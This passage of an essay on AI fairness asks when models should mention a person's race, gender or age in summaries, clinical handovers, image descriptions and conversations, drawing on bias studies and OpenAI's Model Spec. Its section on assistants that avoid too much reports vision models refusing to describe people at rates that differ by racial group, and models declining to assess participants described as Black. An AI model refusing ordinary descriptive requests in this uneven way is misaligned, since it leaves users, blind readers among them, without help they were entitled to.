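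Although the models chose people fairly, a version of BART, an older summariser, trained on BBC news described women differently. In articles about appointments to powerful positions, it wrote "first woman" or "first female" 23 times, "first man" once and "first male" never. It once called Melissa Levin a company's "first female executive", which the article didn't say. When the article used a male name instead, the summary didn't mention gender explicitly.

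A simple version of the Associated Press's test, which checks whether the text makes the attribute's relevance explicit, would miss this mistake. "First female executive" explains why her gender matters, but the model made up that explanation. So a model checking its summary should look for the reason in the source as well as in the draft.

The models also added people whom the articles didn't name, some real and some invented. Of those whose gender the researchers could identify, between 81% and 94% were male, depending on the model. Many were politicians from the time of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, whom the models had apparently learned about in training. The imbalance therefore partly reflects who held power then.

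Steen and Markert repeated the test for race, using names that Americans associate with Black or white people. Most models included both groups about equally often, but the BBC-trained version of BART included people with Black-associated names more often.

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui et al., 2025) ran the gender test on eight newer models. Inclusion bias was still low, from 0.007 for a small Llama model to 0.088 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Claude 4 Sonnet had the worst possible score for hallucination bias, 0.50. On Steen and Markert's definition, this means only that all the invented people whose gender could be identified had the same gender. A model that invented one person in thousands of summaries would get the same score as one that invented hundreds of men and no women.

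These tests are based on the assumption that a good summariser reflects its source without worsening any bias in it. That is a sensible standard for deciding which people to include, since a summary of a report on a men's football match should mostly mention men. It works less well for deciding which attributes to mention. If an article refers to "the pilot" when the pilot is a man and "the female pilot" when she is a woman, a model that copies both phrases is faithful to the source but repeats its practice of specifying gender only for women. Dropping "female" doesn't make the summary less accurate, so the model should drop it unless her gender matters to the story.

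### Describing the same person differently

Summaries can also treat people differently while mentioning their attributes equally often. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) found this in summaries of notes about older people receiving care from a London council. Social workers use such notes to decide how much help someone needs.

Rickman made male and female versions of the notes on 617 people, keeping their illnesses and circumstances the same. Four models summarised each version at six lengths. Two of the models, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, came out in 2024, and the other two in 2019.

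Gemma's summaries used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and about 8% more about mental health. They called men's needs or histories "complex" 167 times and women's 105 times, and used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another, the man had a "complex medical history", while the woman was living alone and independent "despite her limitations".

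Rickman also checked whether Gemma was adding illnesses to the men's summaries or leaving them out of the women's. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented diagnoses in nearly 30,000 summaries from all four models, so the differences came mostly from omission.

The problem with these summaries is what Gemma left out when the person was a woman, such as the chest infection. Counting how often it mentioned gender might not reveal this, because every one of the summaries could use the right pronoun and state the person's gender. Removing "Mrs" and "she" from the finished summary wouldn't restore the missing information.

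Some of the word counts are weaker evidence than they seem. For example, Gemma used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them for men, but it summarised each person's notes at six lengths, so those uses could describe only a few people. The older BART model, by contrast, used the word only for women. Rickman also didn't test whether social workers would offer less care after reading the women's summaries. That seems plausible, particularly when a summary leaves out a diagnosis, but testing it would need a separate experiment.

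Llama 3 showed no significant differences on any of Rickman's measures. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a commentary on this research, concludes that choosing a model is a clinical decision. Mekky and colleagues put summarising in their lowest category of harm because they were thinking of news. A developer whose summaries affect someone's care should treat errors as more serious than they did.

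Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, separated mention from description more strictly. They took 70 short requests, such as for a loan or a visa, each with arguments for and against. They varied the applicant's age, gender and ethnic or national background, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o summarise the requests in English and Dutch. Software then masked the words that revealed these attributes, and the models decided from the masked summary whether to approve the request. If a model had described women's cases more favourably, women would have received more approvals even with their gender hidden.

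The researchers found almost no such effect. The one significant difference favoured 25-year-olds in GPT-3.5's English summaries, and with so many comparisons it could be chance. But when the models decided from the original requests, they tended to favour women, younger people and African-Americans. A caseworker may therefore get a more even-handed account from an AI's summary than from its recommendation. Because the researchers masked the attributes, their method can't show whether the summaries mentioned age or gender when they should have.

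Naming someone's identity in a prompt can also change what a model reports about their story. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small open models summarise 154 life-story interviews with Black and white Americans and list each person's core values. The researchers ran every interview with and without a sentence stating the person's race and gender, such as "The speaker is a Black man."

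With that sentence added, all three models became less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among Black men's values. One model listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. The interviews hadn't changed, so the added sentence caused these shifts. Many of the shifts were small, though, and the researchers say some of the models may still be good enough to use.

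Race was part of many of the stories, so hiding it wouldn't solve the problem. One Black interviewee described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, and a model summarised this as "hatred for white people". A summary that left out race would have lost the point of the passage. The summary needed to mention race and report what the interviewee had said about it.

### The opening line of a clinical case

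American doctors traditionally begin presenting a case to colleagues with a one-line summary that includes the patient's age, sex and race, such as "A 54-year-old Black man presents with chest pain." An AI that summarises medical records has to decide whether to do the same. Age and sex usually belong in the summary because they affect which causes of chest pain are likely, but doctors disagree about whether to include race.

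One argument against including race is that the listener hears it before the symptoms and may interpret the rest through a stereotype. Another is that race is a poor guide to biology. In a 2021 article quoted by Skeptic, the doctors Brett and Goodman called the practice "worth revisiting" because of racism in medicine and because racial categories are "not biologically coherent".

The Hospitalist's *Things We Do for No Reason™* gives an example in which a student introduces Mrs L as "a 54-year-old Black female with chronic kidney disease" who is in hospital with pneumonia. The student then reports that her breathing is improving, she needs less oxygen and her kidney function is stable. Nothing in this update depends on her race, so by the relevance test the student should leave it out.

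Mrs L's case also shows why some doctors want to know a patient's race. An essay in Sensible Medicine notes that researchers have linked variants of the APOL1 gene to kidney disease in West Africans, a major group in African-American ancestry. A doctor trying to find out why Mrs L's kidneys were failing might choose different tests because of her ancestry. The essay also argues that being Black in America is a bigger health risk than many of the risk factors doctors routinely record. It concludes that race doesn't belong in the opening description but should probably always appear in the social history, the part of the record about a patient's life and circumstances.

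Doctors' own experience may affect how relevant they think race is. *Is race medically relevant?* reports on focus groups that discussed an imaginary patient. Most of the Black physicians said that knowing the patient's race would affect their treatment decisions, but few of the white physicians did. Doctors who want to know a patient's race may still not want it in the first sentence of a presentation. McLean, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) asked directors of family medicine training programmes about this in *Attitudes of Family Medicine Program Directors on Including Race in Clinical Presentations*, and seven of the 11 Black directors opposed putting race there.

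Of the 260 directors who answered that question, 36% opposed the practice, 46% supported it in some circumstances and 18% in all. The survey took place in 2021, so opinions may have changed since. The directors' views matter because trainees copy their teachers. In *Mention of a Patient's "Race" in Clinical Presentations*, Finucane (2014) imagines a student, Michaela, who is about to present her first patients to a doctor whose recommendation she needs. Someone in her position is unlikely to challenge the format.

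Professional advice has moved against the traditional opening, but slowly. Anderson and colleagues urged family doctors to reconsider it in 2001, and a reply in *Letters to the Editor* says many clinicians still use it. The University of Pittsburgh's medical school tells staff not to include race in a patient's demographic description. If race is relevant, its *Use of Race/Ethnicity in Case Presentations* suggests putting it in the family or social history, or in the discussion. A clinician writing for JournalFeed also prefers to keep race out of the first sentence, but opposes "peevish rules" that punish students for mentioning it, because some students have good reasons to.

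A medical school in Georgia worried more about what students assume when a case doesn't mention race. *Curating a Case Catalog* reports that the share of the school's teaching cases stating the patient's race rose from 10.2% in 2016 to 95.5% by 2020. The school put race in the social history, as the patient's own description, and sometimes gave a more specific ancestry.

Pittsburgh's rule depends on relevance and Georgia's on consistency, but both keep race out of the opening line. Georgia's approach suits teaching, where a school can choose a mix of imaginary patients and students learn from many cases. In a real handover, a doctor has to act quickly on one patient, and irrelevant details take attention away from the symptoms.

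There is less evidence than the debate suggests that the opening line itself changes doctors' decisions. McLean and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that it can activate stereotypes, but their own survey asked only for opinions. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* examined 54,936 hospital admission notes and found that doctors were more likely to cast doubt on what Black patients said than on what white patients said. This is a reason for concern about bias, but doctors who meet a patient can form an impression of the patient's race without an opening line. Removing race from that line might help colleagues who only read the notes, but the doubting language would remain.

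An AI summary of a patient's notes could remove "Black" from the first line but keep "claims to be in pain", which would pass on the doctor's doubt while hiding a possible reason for it. "Reports pain" would be better unless the notes give evidence for the doubt.

Models can be sensitive to the opening line too. Mekky and colleagues took 308 medical exam questions, changed how each introduced the patient, for example with "a Western man presents", and compared how accurately models answered the different versions. On their scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means steadier accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.81, GPT-4.1 scored 0.36 and a small Llama model scored 0.18. The versions varied gender as well as ethnicity, so the scores don't isolate the effect of race, but they suggest that a model's answer can depend on how the patient is introduced. This matters if a hospital uses one AI to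 summarise records and another to suggest diagnoses from those summaries.

For a full summary, a model can follow the compromise many of these doctors reached. It should begin with age, sex and symptoms, and put race in the social history, saying whether the patient or somebody else supplied it. If race or ancestry affects a decision, the model should mention it next to that decision and explain why it matters. Mrs L's summary might mention West African ancestry, if her record contains it, beside a question about the cause of her kidney disease.

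A one-line handover has no social history section where the model could put race, so it has to decide whether to mention race in the line itself. It should leave race out of the line about Mrs L's pneumonia. The doctor can open the record if a question about her kidneys comes up.

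## Assistants in conversation

Unlike the reader of a written record, someone talking to an AI assistant can ask about a missing detail and correct the assistant if it guesses wrong. But conversation also creates problems. The person in a photograph may be the user, who will read how the assistant describes them, and the assistant may remember the user's age or ethnicity from a chat months earlier.

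### What the developers' rules cover

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) included the guideline "Don't make unprompted personal comments", which told models not to make observations about users that they hadn't asked for. In one example of a violation, a user asks about the weather, and the model adds that the day is "perfect for someone with your sense of style". In another example, someone asks for help with algebra while a television is on in the background, and the good answer goes straight to the algebra. The guideline therefore seems to have covered things a model sees or overhears, so a model that could see the user through a camera shouldn't have begun the algebra lesson with a remark about their age.

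The guideline covered only the user, so it didn't restrict what a model wrote about other people in a photograph or a document. A more general sentence in the same version applied to them too: a model "should treat all demographics equally, but can celebrate or discuss differences". In OpenAI's example, a user is proud to be "[Black/Asian/white/…]", and the model gives the same friendly reply whichever group is named.

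It isn't clear whether either rule still exists. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, listed in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also retired much of the detailed style guidance. The guideline on personal comments was in a chapter called "Use appropriate style", so it may have gone too. The sentence about demographics was in a section called "Love humanity", which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) lists among the things OpenAI removed. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style. The same is true of personal comments, since a remark about someone's race can hurt them whatever its tone.

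A related new part of the Spec covers the use of context, which includes earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tool results. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, quotes the main rule, that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should weigh the benefit of using a piece of context against the risk that it is out of date, misunderstood or unsuitable for the audience.

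Both rules would exclude the remark about the user's sense of style, but the old one depended on whether the user had asked, while the new one depends on whether the context is useful. Suppose someone is practising for a video interview and asks only for feedback on their answers. Under the new rule, a model could mention that the window behind them leaves their face in shadow, which the old rule, read strictly, ruled out. The new rule leaves more to the model's judgement, so a model with poor judgement could also volunteer that the user looks tired or old.

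These rules are defaults, and users can change them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a user who asks a model to "roast" them should generally get what they asked for, despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse. According to Mowshowitz, guidelines are the weakest kind of default, and context alone can override them. The rules also describe what OpenAI is aiming for, and KIberblick quotes the company's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

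Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Specific rules make it easier to predict what a model should do in a familiar case, while good character might help more in a case that no rule covers. Google's removal of gender labels and Microsoft's option for neutral captions offer little guidance for conversational assistants, because both apply to services that label images without talking to anyone.

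### Four requests

A user who asks an assistant to "describe this photo" hasn't said which details to include. Suppose the photo shows three people and a birthday cake. The user asked for a description, so comments on people's appearance are welcome, even if one of the three is the user. A useful rule from OpenAI in 2025 was to leave out a detail if the model is unsure of it and the answer doesn't need it. The assistant can say that a child is blowing out the candles, since this is obvious and explains the scene, but it should leave out a guess that the family is Filipino.

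In a chat, the assistant can give a short description and offer to say more about what each person looks like. This is harder when a developer's software sends the same request with 10,000 photographs. OpenAI encouraged models to ask clarifying questions only when a person was there to answer, and expected them to proceed despite any ambiguity when software was going to use the output. The model's default matters far more in that case than in a chat, because it determines what all 10,000 descriptions mention.

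Suppose the user asks, "Which of these people is my aunt? She is the oldest." Age is relevant here because the user has given it as a clue, which lets the assistant identify the aunt without recognising her face. "Aunt" also narrows the search to women, although the assistant then has to judge gender from appearance. Race doesn't help, since relatives can differ in race, and an assistant that chose whoever looked most like the user might pick the wrong person.

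The assistant only has to put people in order of age, which can be much easier than estimating each person's age. If the errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of five years, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7.1 years. The assistant will then put two women in the right order 99.8% of the time if they are 20 years apart, 92% of the time if they are ten years apart, and 66% of the time if they are three years apart.

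When the age gap is large, a good answer is "She's probably the woman on the left, with white hair and a green cardigan." This gives the user details to check without stating an age. When two women look about the same age, the assistant should describe both. It should also allow that the user may have meant the oldest of several aunts, in which case the oldest person in the photo could be a grandmother. Refusing to answer because nobody can tell a person's age from a photo would be unhelpful, since the user didn't ask for an age.

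Someone who sends a selfie and asks "How do I look for the interview?" is inviting personal comments, but probably only on whether their clothes suit the job and whether anything is out of place. OpenAI wanted its models to sound like a colleague by default and not to sugar-coat things. A tactful colleague would point out a crooked collar but wouldn't tell the person they look good for their age.

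A user can make age relevant by asking, "Do I look too old for this job?" The assistant should then answer, perhaps by saying that nothing about the outfit looks dated and that it can't tell how the interviewer will react. Similarly, the assistant can say that a jacket fits well without deciding whether the user is a man or a woman, but if the user says she is a woman and asks about a law firm's dress code, her gender may affect the answer.

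A rule about mentioning attributes won't prevent every problem when a user asks how to look professional. If an assistant tells a Black applicant to straighten her hair, it hasn't mentioned race, but it has judged her by a standard that favours people with naturally straight hair. Developers have to check the advice itself as well as whether it mentions a person's attributes.

For "Write a bio from these notes", the attributes may be in the text already. Suppose the notes are:

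> Mei Chen, 61, was born in Taipei, taught chemistry for thirty years, started a Saturday science club for girls, and joined the school board in 2019.

Chen's gender isn't in these notes. An assistant that writes "she" has inferred gender from the name or the club, and one that writes "Taiwanese American" has inferred an identity from a birthplace. OpenAI told models translating or reformatting a text not to change anything the user hadn't asked them to change. Writing a bio allows more freedom, because the assistant has to select and rephrase, but the principle still counts against adding facts. The assistant can use "Chen" throughout or ask which pronoun to use.

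Whether to include Chen's age and birthplace depends on where the bio will appear. Neither is likely to matter in a conference programme if the talk is about teaching chemistry, but her birthplace would matter if the talk were about schools in Taiwan. If the assistant doesn't know how the bio will be used, it could leave both out and tell the user, since Chen may be proud of where she comes from and want it mentioned. In a passage of the new Spec quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Leaving the details out without telling the user would be a small example of this.

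### When assistants avoid too much

An assistant can avoid all these judgements by refusing to discuss people's appearance, but then it is useless for three of the four requests. Refusals can also fall unevenly, as Qwen2-VL's did in *VISTA*. For that audit, researchers generated ten images of people from each of five groups, asked six models ten questions about each image and collected ten answers to each question. Phi-3.5-Vision, another of the six, refused even more often than Qwen2-VL:

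| Group shown | Qwen2-VL | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 50.8% | 64.7% |
| Hispanic | 41.4% | 60.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 37.5% | 49.1% |
| White | 36.6% | 58.3% |
| Black | 35.4% | 54.4% |

Both models refused most often when the person was Asian. Each also refused more often for white people than for at least one other group, so treating white people as the default does not fully explain the pattern. A refusal could be a blank answer, a general warning about judging people by their appearance, or a statement such as "I cannot describe this person."

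Some of these refusals were reasonable. Six of the ten questions asked for a description, but the other four asked about traits such as personality, which a photograph doesn't show. Even if Phi-3.5-Vision refused those four every time, they would account for only 40 points of its 57% average refusal rate, so it must also have refused at least 28% of the requests for a description. Qwen2-VL evidently refused some of those requests too. Its 40% average could in theory have come entirely from the questions about traits, but the gaps between groups appeared with both kinds of question.

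With only ten images per group, a single image that a model always refused to discuss would add ten percentage points to that group's rate. The gaps persisted with ten real photographs per group, so they are less likely to be a fluke. Both models date from 2024, so the figures don't show how often current assistants refuse.

A model that rarely refuses can still answer badly. LLaVA-NeXT refused only 1.5% of the questions about Black people, but when asked about a Black person's positive qualities, it linked facial symmetry and skin tone to personal qualities. InternVL2 also answered questions about people, but it added that an image can't show someone's personality. That is better than refusing or guessing, because the user still gets a description.

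A model can also complete a task but ignore what someone has contributed to it. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game involving two urns, one with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. The model learns the colour of one chip and has to judge which urn it came from. Another participant then reports the colour of a second chip from the same urn. These reports are true 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know that, so it has to estimate the participant's reliability on a scale from 0 to 1.

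An estimate of 0.5 means the participant is as likely to report the wrong colour as the right one, so the report is worthless. The researchers counted an answer of exactly 0.5 as declining to assess the participant. Models often answered 0.5 but almost never slightly higher, which suggests that declining was a separate decision and not just strong distrust.

The researchers described the participant in 22 ways, such as "another participant", "a Black participant" and "a white elementary school girl". They ran each description 30 times on each of ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, for a total of 6,600 sessions. A configuration is a model at a particular setting for how much it reasons before answering. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, showed the widest gap at its high setting. It declined to assess 46% of the participants described as Black and 9% of those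 described as white.

When Luna did assess a participant, it trusted the Black ones slightly more, at 0.85 on average compared with 0.81 for the white ones. A researcher who left out the sessions where it declined would conclude that Luna slightly favoured Black participants. Counting those sessions as 0.5 reverses the result:

Black: 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.69

White: 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.78

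In contrast, GPT-5.6 Terra declined to assess white participants more often than Black ones, and Claude Opus 5 never declined to assess anyone. Models also declined more often when the prompt described the participant as left-handed or tall than when it gave no description.

This study measures how much weight a model gives to a person's report. Nobody asked the models to describe anyone, so the 46% doesn't measure how often they omit race from captions or refuse to discuss a photograph. It supports the narrower conclusion that some models react to a racial term by discarding useful information along with the race. In the game, the right response was to ignore the participant's race and still use the report.

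A developer who tells an assistant to ignore race may find that it often declines to assess people at all. When Arnold and colleagues instructed a model to treat the description as irrelevant and assess everyone alike, it declined to assess between 63% and 93% of participants in every group, including those without a description. The researchers had more success when they scored the model's estimates over twelve rounds and showed it after each round whether the report was true. In four of the five configurations they tested this way, the gap in trust between Black and white participants fell below 0.02 by the last rounds. A captioning model can't easily learn this way, because no later event reveals whether it should have mentioned someone's race.

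The study also suggests that mentioning a person's race unnecessarily could do another kind of harm. Suppose an assistant summarises a message as "A Black colleague reported that the lift is broken", and a second model reads the summary to decide whether to send an engineer. If the second model behaves like Luna, the word "Black" might lead it to disregard the report. The study didn't test summaries, but this risk is another reason to leave the word out when it serves no purpose.

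### What an assistant remembers

An assistant with memory may know a user's age, gender or ethnicity before a conversation starts. Deciding whether to mention the attribute is easiest when it changes the answer. If a user who has said she is 67 asks about travel insurance, her age may affect the price and which policies she can buy. If a user who has mentioned having dark skin asks for a sunscreen, it helps to know that some leave a pale film that is more visible on dark skin. If the assistant brings up what these users said earlier, they don't have to repeat it.

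Mentioning a user's race, gender or age is intrusive when it doesn't affect the answer. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg doesn't need to hear that the method is easy "even at 67". A user who once mentioned being Korean may not want a remark about Korean food with every recipe. These remarks don't help, and they remind the user that the assistant has been keeping track of personal details.

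KIberblick describes several rules in the new Spec that apply to remembered attributes. A model should distinguish between what the user said and what it inferred, and shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. A user who asks about menopause symptoms may be a woman in her fifties, but could also be a husband, a daughter or a journalist. An assistant that stores "woman, about 50" will misdescribe the others in later chats, and they may never find out why its advice seems odd.

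Even an attribute the user stated can go out of date. Someone who said "I'm 64" two years ago is now about 66, so the assistant should preferably remember the year of birth. Pronouns can also change, and an assistant that keeps using old ones may hurt someone who has recently come out as transgender. When the user corrects a pronoun, the assistant should follow the correction, because under the Spec a preference inferred from context never overrides an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank.

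An assistant should also consider who will read or hear a description. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model that she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. If Mei Chen's age came up in an earlier chat about pensions, an assistant shouldn't add it to her conference bio. A voice assistant has to be especially careful, because it may be speaking to a room full of people.

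Most people would agree about the pregnancy. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Spec because several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. One can make a harder case from an example in the 2025 version, in which a user who is fed up with their job asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. OpenAI preferred a reply that first reminded the user of their previously mentioned goal of saving for a home.

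Suppose a user asks an assistant to help with her resignation letter, and the assistant remembers that she is 61. If leaving before her next birthday would reduce her pension, she would probably want to know before sending the letter. The assistant should mention this pension rule because it applies to her, and then help with the letter if she still wants it. Warning her that people her age struggle to find work would be harder to justify. That generalisation may be true of many people, but she has probably thought of it already, and the assistant knows little about her own prospects.

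An assistant must also decide whether to tell the user when it relies on a remembered attribute. Mowshowitz summarises the new guidance as telling models to work such information in "silently or naturally" when possible. This suits a preference for short answers, but it is risky with age, race or gender. Suppose a 67-year-old who has lifted weights for decades asks for a strength-training plan, and the assistant chooses light weights because of her age without saying so. The plan is wrong for her, and she can't tell why. If the assistant says "I've started you on light weights because you said you're 67, but we can go heavier if you already train", she can correct it.

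An assistant should mention an attribute that changes its advice, but mentioning the attribute doesn't make every use of it acceptable. If a woman asks what salary to request, the assistant shouldn't suggest a lower figure because of her gender, even if it tells her the reason.

According to KIberblick, users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and a model should answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. The site suggests testing this by asking the model why it personalised an answer, but the model's explanation may not match what influenced the answer. Arnold and colleagues found that models gave the same justification for reliability estimates from 0.5 to 1.0. A user can learn more by asking the question again with memory off and comparing the answers.

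## Writing a rule and checking it

Since developers cannot write a separate instruction for every photograph, summary and chat, they can instead put the questions about purpose, evidence and consistency in a fixed order and then measure how well a model follows them.

### An ordered procedure

For each attribute of each person, a model could work through five questions:

1. Did the user ask for it? If so, go to question 3, unless the request has a purpose the developer wouldn't defend, such as screening out older job applicants.
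2. Does it serve the known purpose? Treat the attribute as a separate claim ("The doctor is Black") and ask whether it helps the reader identify someone, understand an event or make a decision. If it doesn't, leave it out and go to question 4. If the purpose is unknown, use a default.
3. Is there adequate evidence? The person's own description is usually enough, while a guess from appearance has to pass the threshold rule. If the evidence is too weak, describe what is visible, or tell a user who asked that the picture doesn't show it.
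4. Would the description say the same about someone from another group in the same position? If not, change it until it would.
5. Which wording, and how much detail? Use the least specific term that serves the purpose, and give the reason for the mention if readers couldn't work it out.

Relevance comes before evidence because models predict some attributes, especially gender, with very high confidence. A model that started with its most confident predictions would tend to mention gender everywhere.

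Question 4 also applies when a model leaves a trait out. A model that is about to write "a doctor" for a white man should check that it would write the same for a Black woman on the same page. This comparison is only hypothetical while the model is writing, so the developer also has to test real pairs of cases afterwards.

### A default for unknown purposes

When a model doesn't know what a description is for, it can say little or say what is visible.

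Saying little avoids wrong and pointless labels, and readers who want to know more can often ask.

Describing what is visible means blind readers don't have to guess. The description's purpose is unknown, and appearance may matter for it. A model that describes everyone's appearance also doesn't have to judge when race is relevant, and those judgments can lead to uneven treatment.

The better default depends on whether the reader can get the information another way. A chat user can reply, and the reader of a summary can often open the source, so in those cases the model should say little about race, gender or age. When alt text is the only description available, the model should describe each main person's skin, hair and broad life stage, based on what is visible. For a crowd, one phrase about the whole group is enough.

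### Three examples

A newspaper asks for a caption for a photograph of a firefighter carrying a small boy out of a flooded house, to go with an article about the flood. Nobody has asked for race, gender or age, but the boy's age helps explain why someone is carrying him, and he is obviously a child. The firefighter's race and gender don't help explain the scene. The caption can be "A firefighter carries a child out of a flooded house", and it would be the same for any firefighter. If the article were about the town's first all-women fire crew, the firefighter's gender would be relevant, and the article would provide evidence of it. The caption should then mention the crew, which also tells readers why gender matters.

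On a dating app, a blind user asks what Sam looks like. Sam's profile lists "34, non-binary", and the photo shows Sam beside a friend. The profile gives Sam's age and gender, so the model shouldn't guess either from the face. Because the user asked about appearance, the model can add Sam's short black hair, light brown skin and wide smile, provided it also mentions skin tone when describing white users. It should describe the friend in only a few words. If the user then asks whether Sam is Asian, the model should say that the profile doesn't include that and repeat what is visible. Refusing because these details could help people filter dates by race would restrict only blind users, since sighted users can already do that by looking.

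A care home wants a short handover for the night carer from this note:

> Mrs Okafor, 84, was born in Nigeria and used to teach maths. She fell on Tuesday and now needs two people to help her stand. She has a pressure sore on her heel. She wants a woman to wash her.

The carer needs to know about the fall, the sore and Mrs Okafor's wish. Her age would matter to a doctor choosing a dose, but it doesn't change how the carer helps her stand. Skin tone could matter, because redness around a sore is harder to see on dark skin, but a birthplace is poor evidence of it and the carer will see her skin anyway. The comparison with another group matters most here, since Rickman found that one model's summaries described women's health problems less fully than men's. A handover about Mr Okafor should also mention the sore and the need for two people.

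### Deciding what counts as relevant

To check whether a model follows the procedure, a developer needs examples labelled by whether a person's race, gender or age is relevant. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, made 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They labelled 1,737 pairs "invariant", meaning that both prompts should get the same response, as with requests for cooking instructions. They labelled another 379 "dependent", such as requests for notable female or male film-makers. The remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, were "agnostic", because a response could reasonably take race or gender into account or ignore it.

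The "agnostic" label, which covers 18% of the pairs, is worth copying because without it a developer would penalise models for choices on which reasonable people disagree.

Demir and colleagues' labeling method is less suitable for a final test. They had a single AI model apply a policy that domain experts had helped to write. This is cheap and consistent, but it can't show where people would disagree, and it repeats the policy's choices. For example, the policy treats positively framed requests as invariant by default, and the researchers acknowledge that such choices are contestable.

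People should therefore label at least a sample, with several annotators for each item. The annotators should include blind readers, who depend on the descriptions, and members of the groups described, who may notice harms that others miss. In their study of captions, Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that measurement should draw on the experience of people whom captions have harmed or could harm. Annotators should see the picture, the surrounding page and a note on who will read it, but no caption. They should judge each attribute separately.

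The developer should also keep each annotator's answers. Suppose five blind and five sighted annotators judge 100 staff photographs. The blind annotators all say that race matters in 60 of them, and the sighted annotators all say that it matters in only 20 of those 60. For the 40 photographs on which the groups disagree, the average is 50%, which makes the photographs look ambiguous even though each group is unanimous. If a model mentions race in just the 20, it misses no relevant cases by the sighted annotators' labels, but it misses 40 of 60 by the blind annotators' labels. The developer should report both results and then decide whose needs the captions serve.

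### Precision and recall

Once the labels exist, mentioning an attribute becomes a classification task, and a developer can use two standard scores:

Precision = correct and relevant mentions / all mentions

Recall = correct and relevant mentions / all cases where the attribute is relevant

Over-mention and misattribution lower precision, while under-mention lowers recall. A mention that names the wrong race lowers both if race was relevant.

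The 400 images used earlier to illustrate consistency show how the scores work. Race matters in 50 of them, and the model over-mentions it mainly for Black people. Assume that it always names the right race, and compare it with a model that never mentions race:

| | Images of Black people | Images of white people | All images | All images, race never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 36/68 = 53% | 9/11 = 82% | 45/79 = 57% | Undefined |
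| Recall | 36/40 = 90% | 9/10 = 90% | 45/50 = 90% | 0/50 = 0% |
| Accuracy | 164/200 = 82% | 197/200 = 98.5% | 361/400 = 90% | 350/400 = 87.5% |

The silent model's accuracy, the share of images it handles correctly, is nearly as high as the other model's, because race is irrelevant in most images. It also meets all three consistency standards. Its precision is 0/0, which a careless evaluator might record as a perfect score or leave out of the report. Only its recall shows that it fails every time race matters.

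Precision is a poor way to compare groups because it depends on how often the attribute is relevant. If the first model over-mentioned race at a rate of 1% for everyone, its precision would be about 96% for Black people and 82% for white people, even though it treated them alike. Developers should compare groups by recall and the rate of over-mention instead.

### When a prompt suppresses too much

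A model can also mention a trait less often without stopping entirely, as Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found with gender in *BioPro*. They used COCO photographs that annotators had sorted by whether a person's gender was clear, and counted how often captions contained a gendered word. They then told the models not to assign a gender when the picture was ambiguous, and also tested their own method, BioPro.

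BioPro changes the model's internal representation of an image. It compares 5,000 pairs of artificial images that differ only in gender, finds the main directions in which their representations differ, and removes the part of a new image's representation that lies along those directions. It does this only when that part is small, on the assumption that a large one means the person's gender is clear.

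These are the results for LLaVA-1.5, an older open model. The last row is a calculation for a model that never uses a gendered word:

| | Gendered words, gender unclear | Gendered words, gender clear | Composite score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36% | 80% | 36 |
| Stricter of two prompts | 16% | 55% | 30 |
| BioPro | 23% | 69% | 26 |
| Never mentions gender | 0% | 0% | 80 |

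The prompt removed many unsupported guesses, but it also cut mentions in clear cases by 25 points, although the instruction wasn't about those cases. The composite score penalises both failings:

√(*u*² + (*c* − *c*₀)²)

Here *u* is the rate for unclear images, *c* is the rate for clear ones, and *c*₀ is the original model's rate for clear ones. With LLaVA-NeXT, which made fewer guesses to begin with, the stricter prompt raised the score from 16 to 35, so by this measure the prompt did more harm than good.

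The score treats the original model's behavior as correct, which is a weakness. If that model mentioned gender too often when gender was clear but irrelevant, a better model would get a worse score. Lin and colleagues measure whether the picture gives evidence of gender, not whether the reader needs to know it. A developer who wants to test both should replace *c*₀ with the mention rate that the relevance labels imply.

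### Difference awareness

Many fairness tests have the same gap as accuracy in the example above, because a model can pass by treating everyone alike. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that 32 were based on this idea.

Their alternative has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, the right answer treats two groups differently in 1,000 questions and the same in the other 1,000. Four sets concern facts, such as US law on when employers may treat groups differently. The other four depend on stated values. One question in these sets asks whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, and a matching question asks the same about a tiara.

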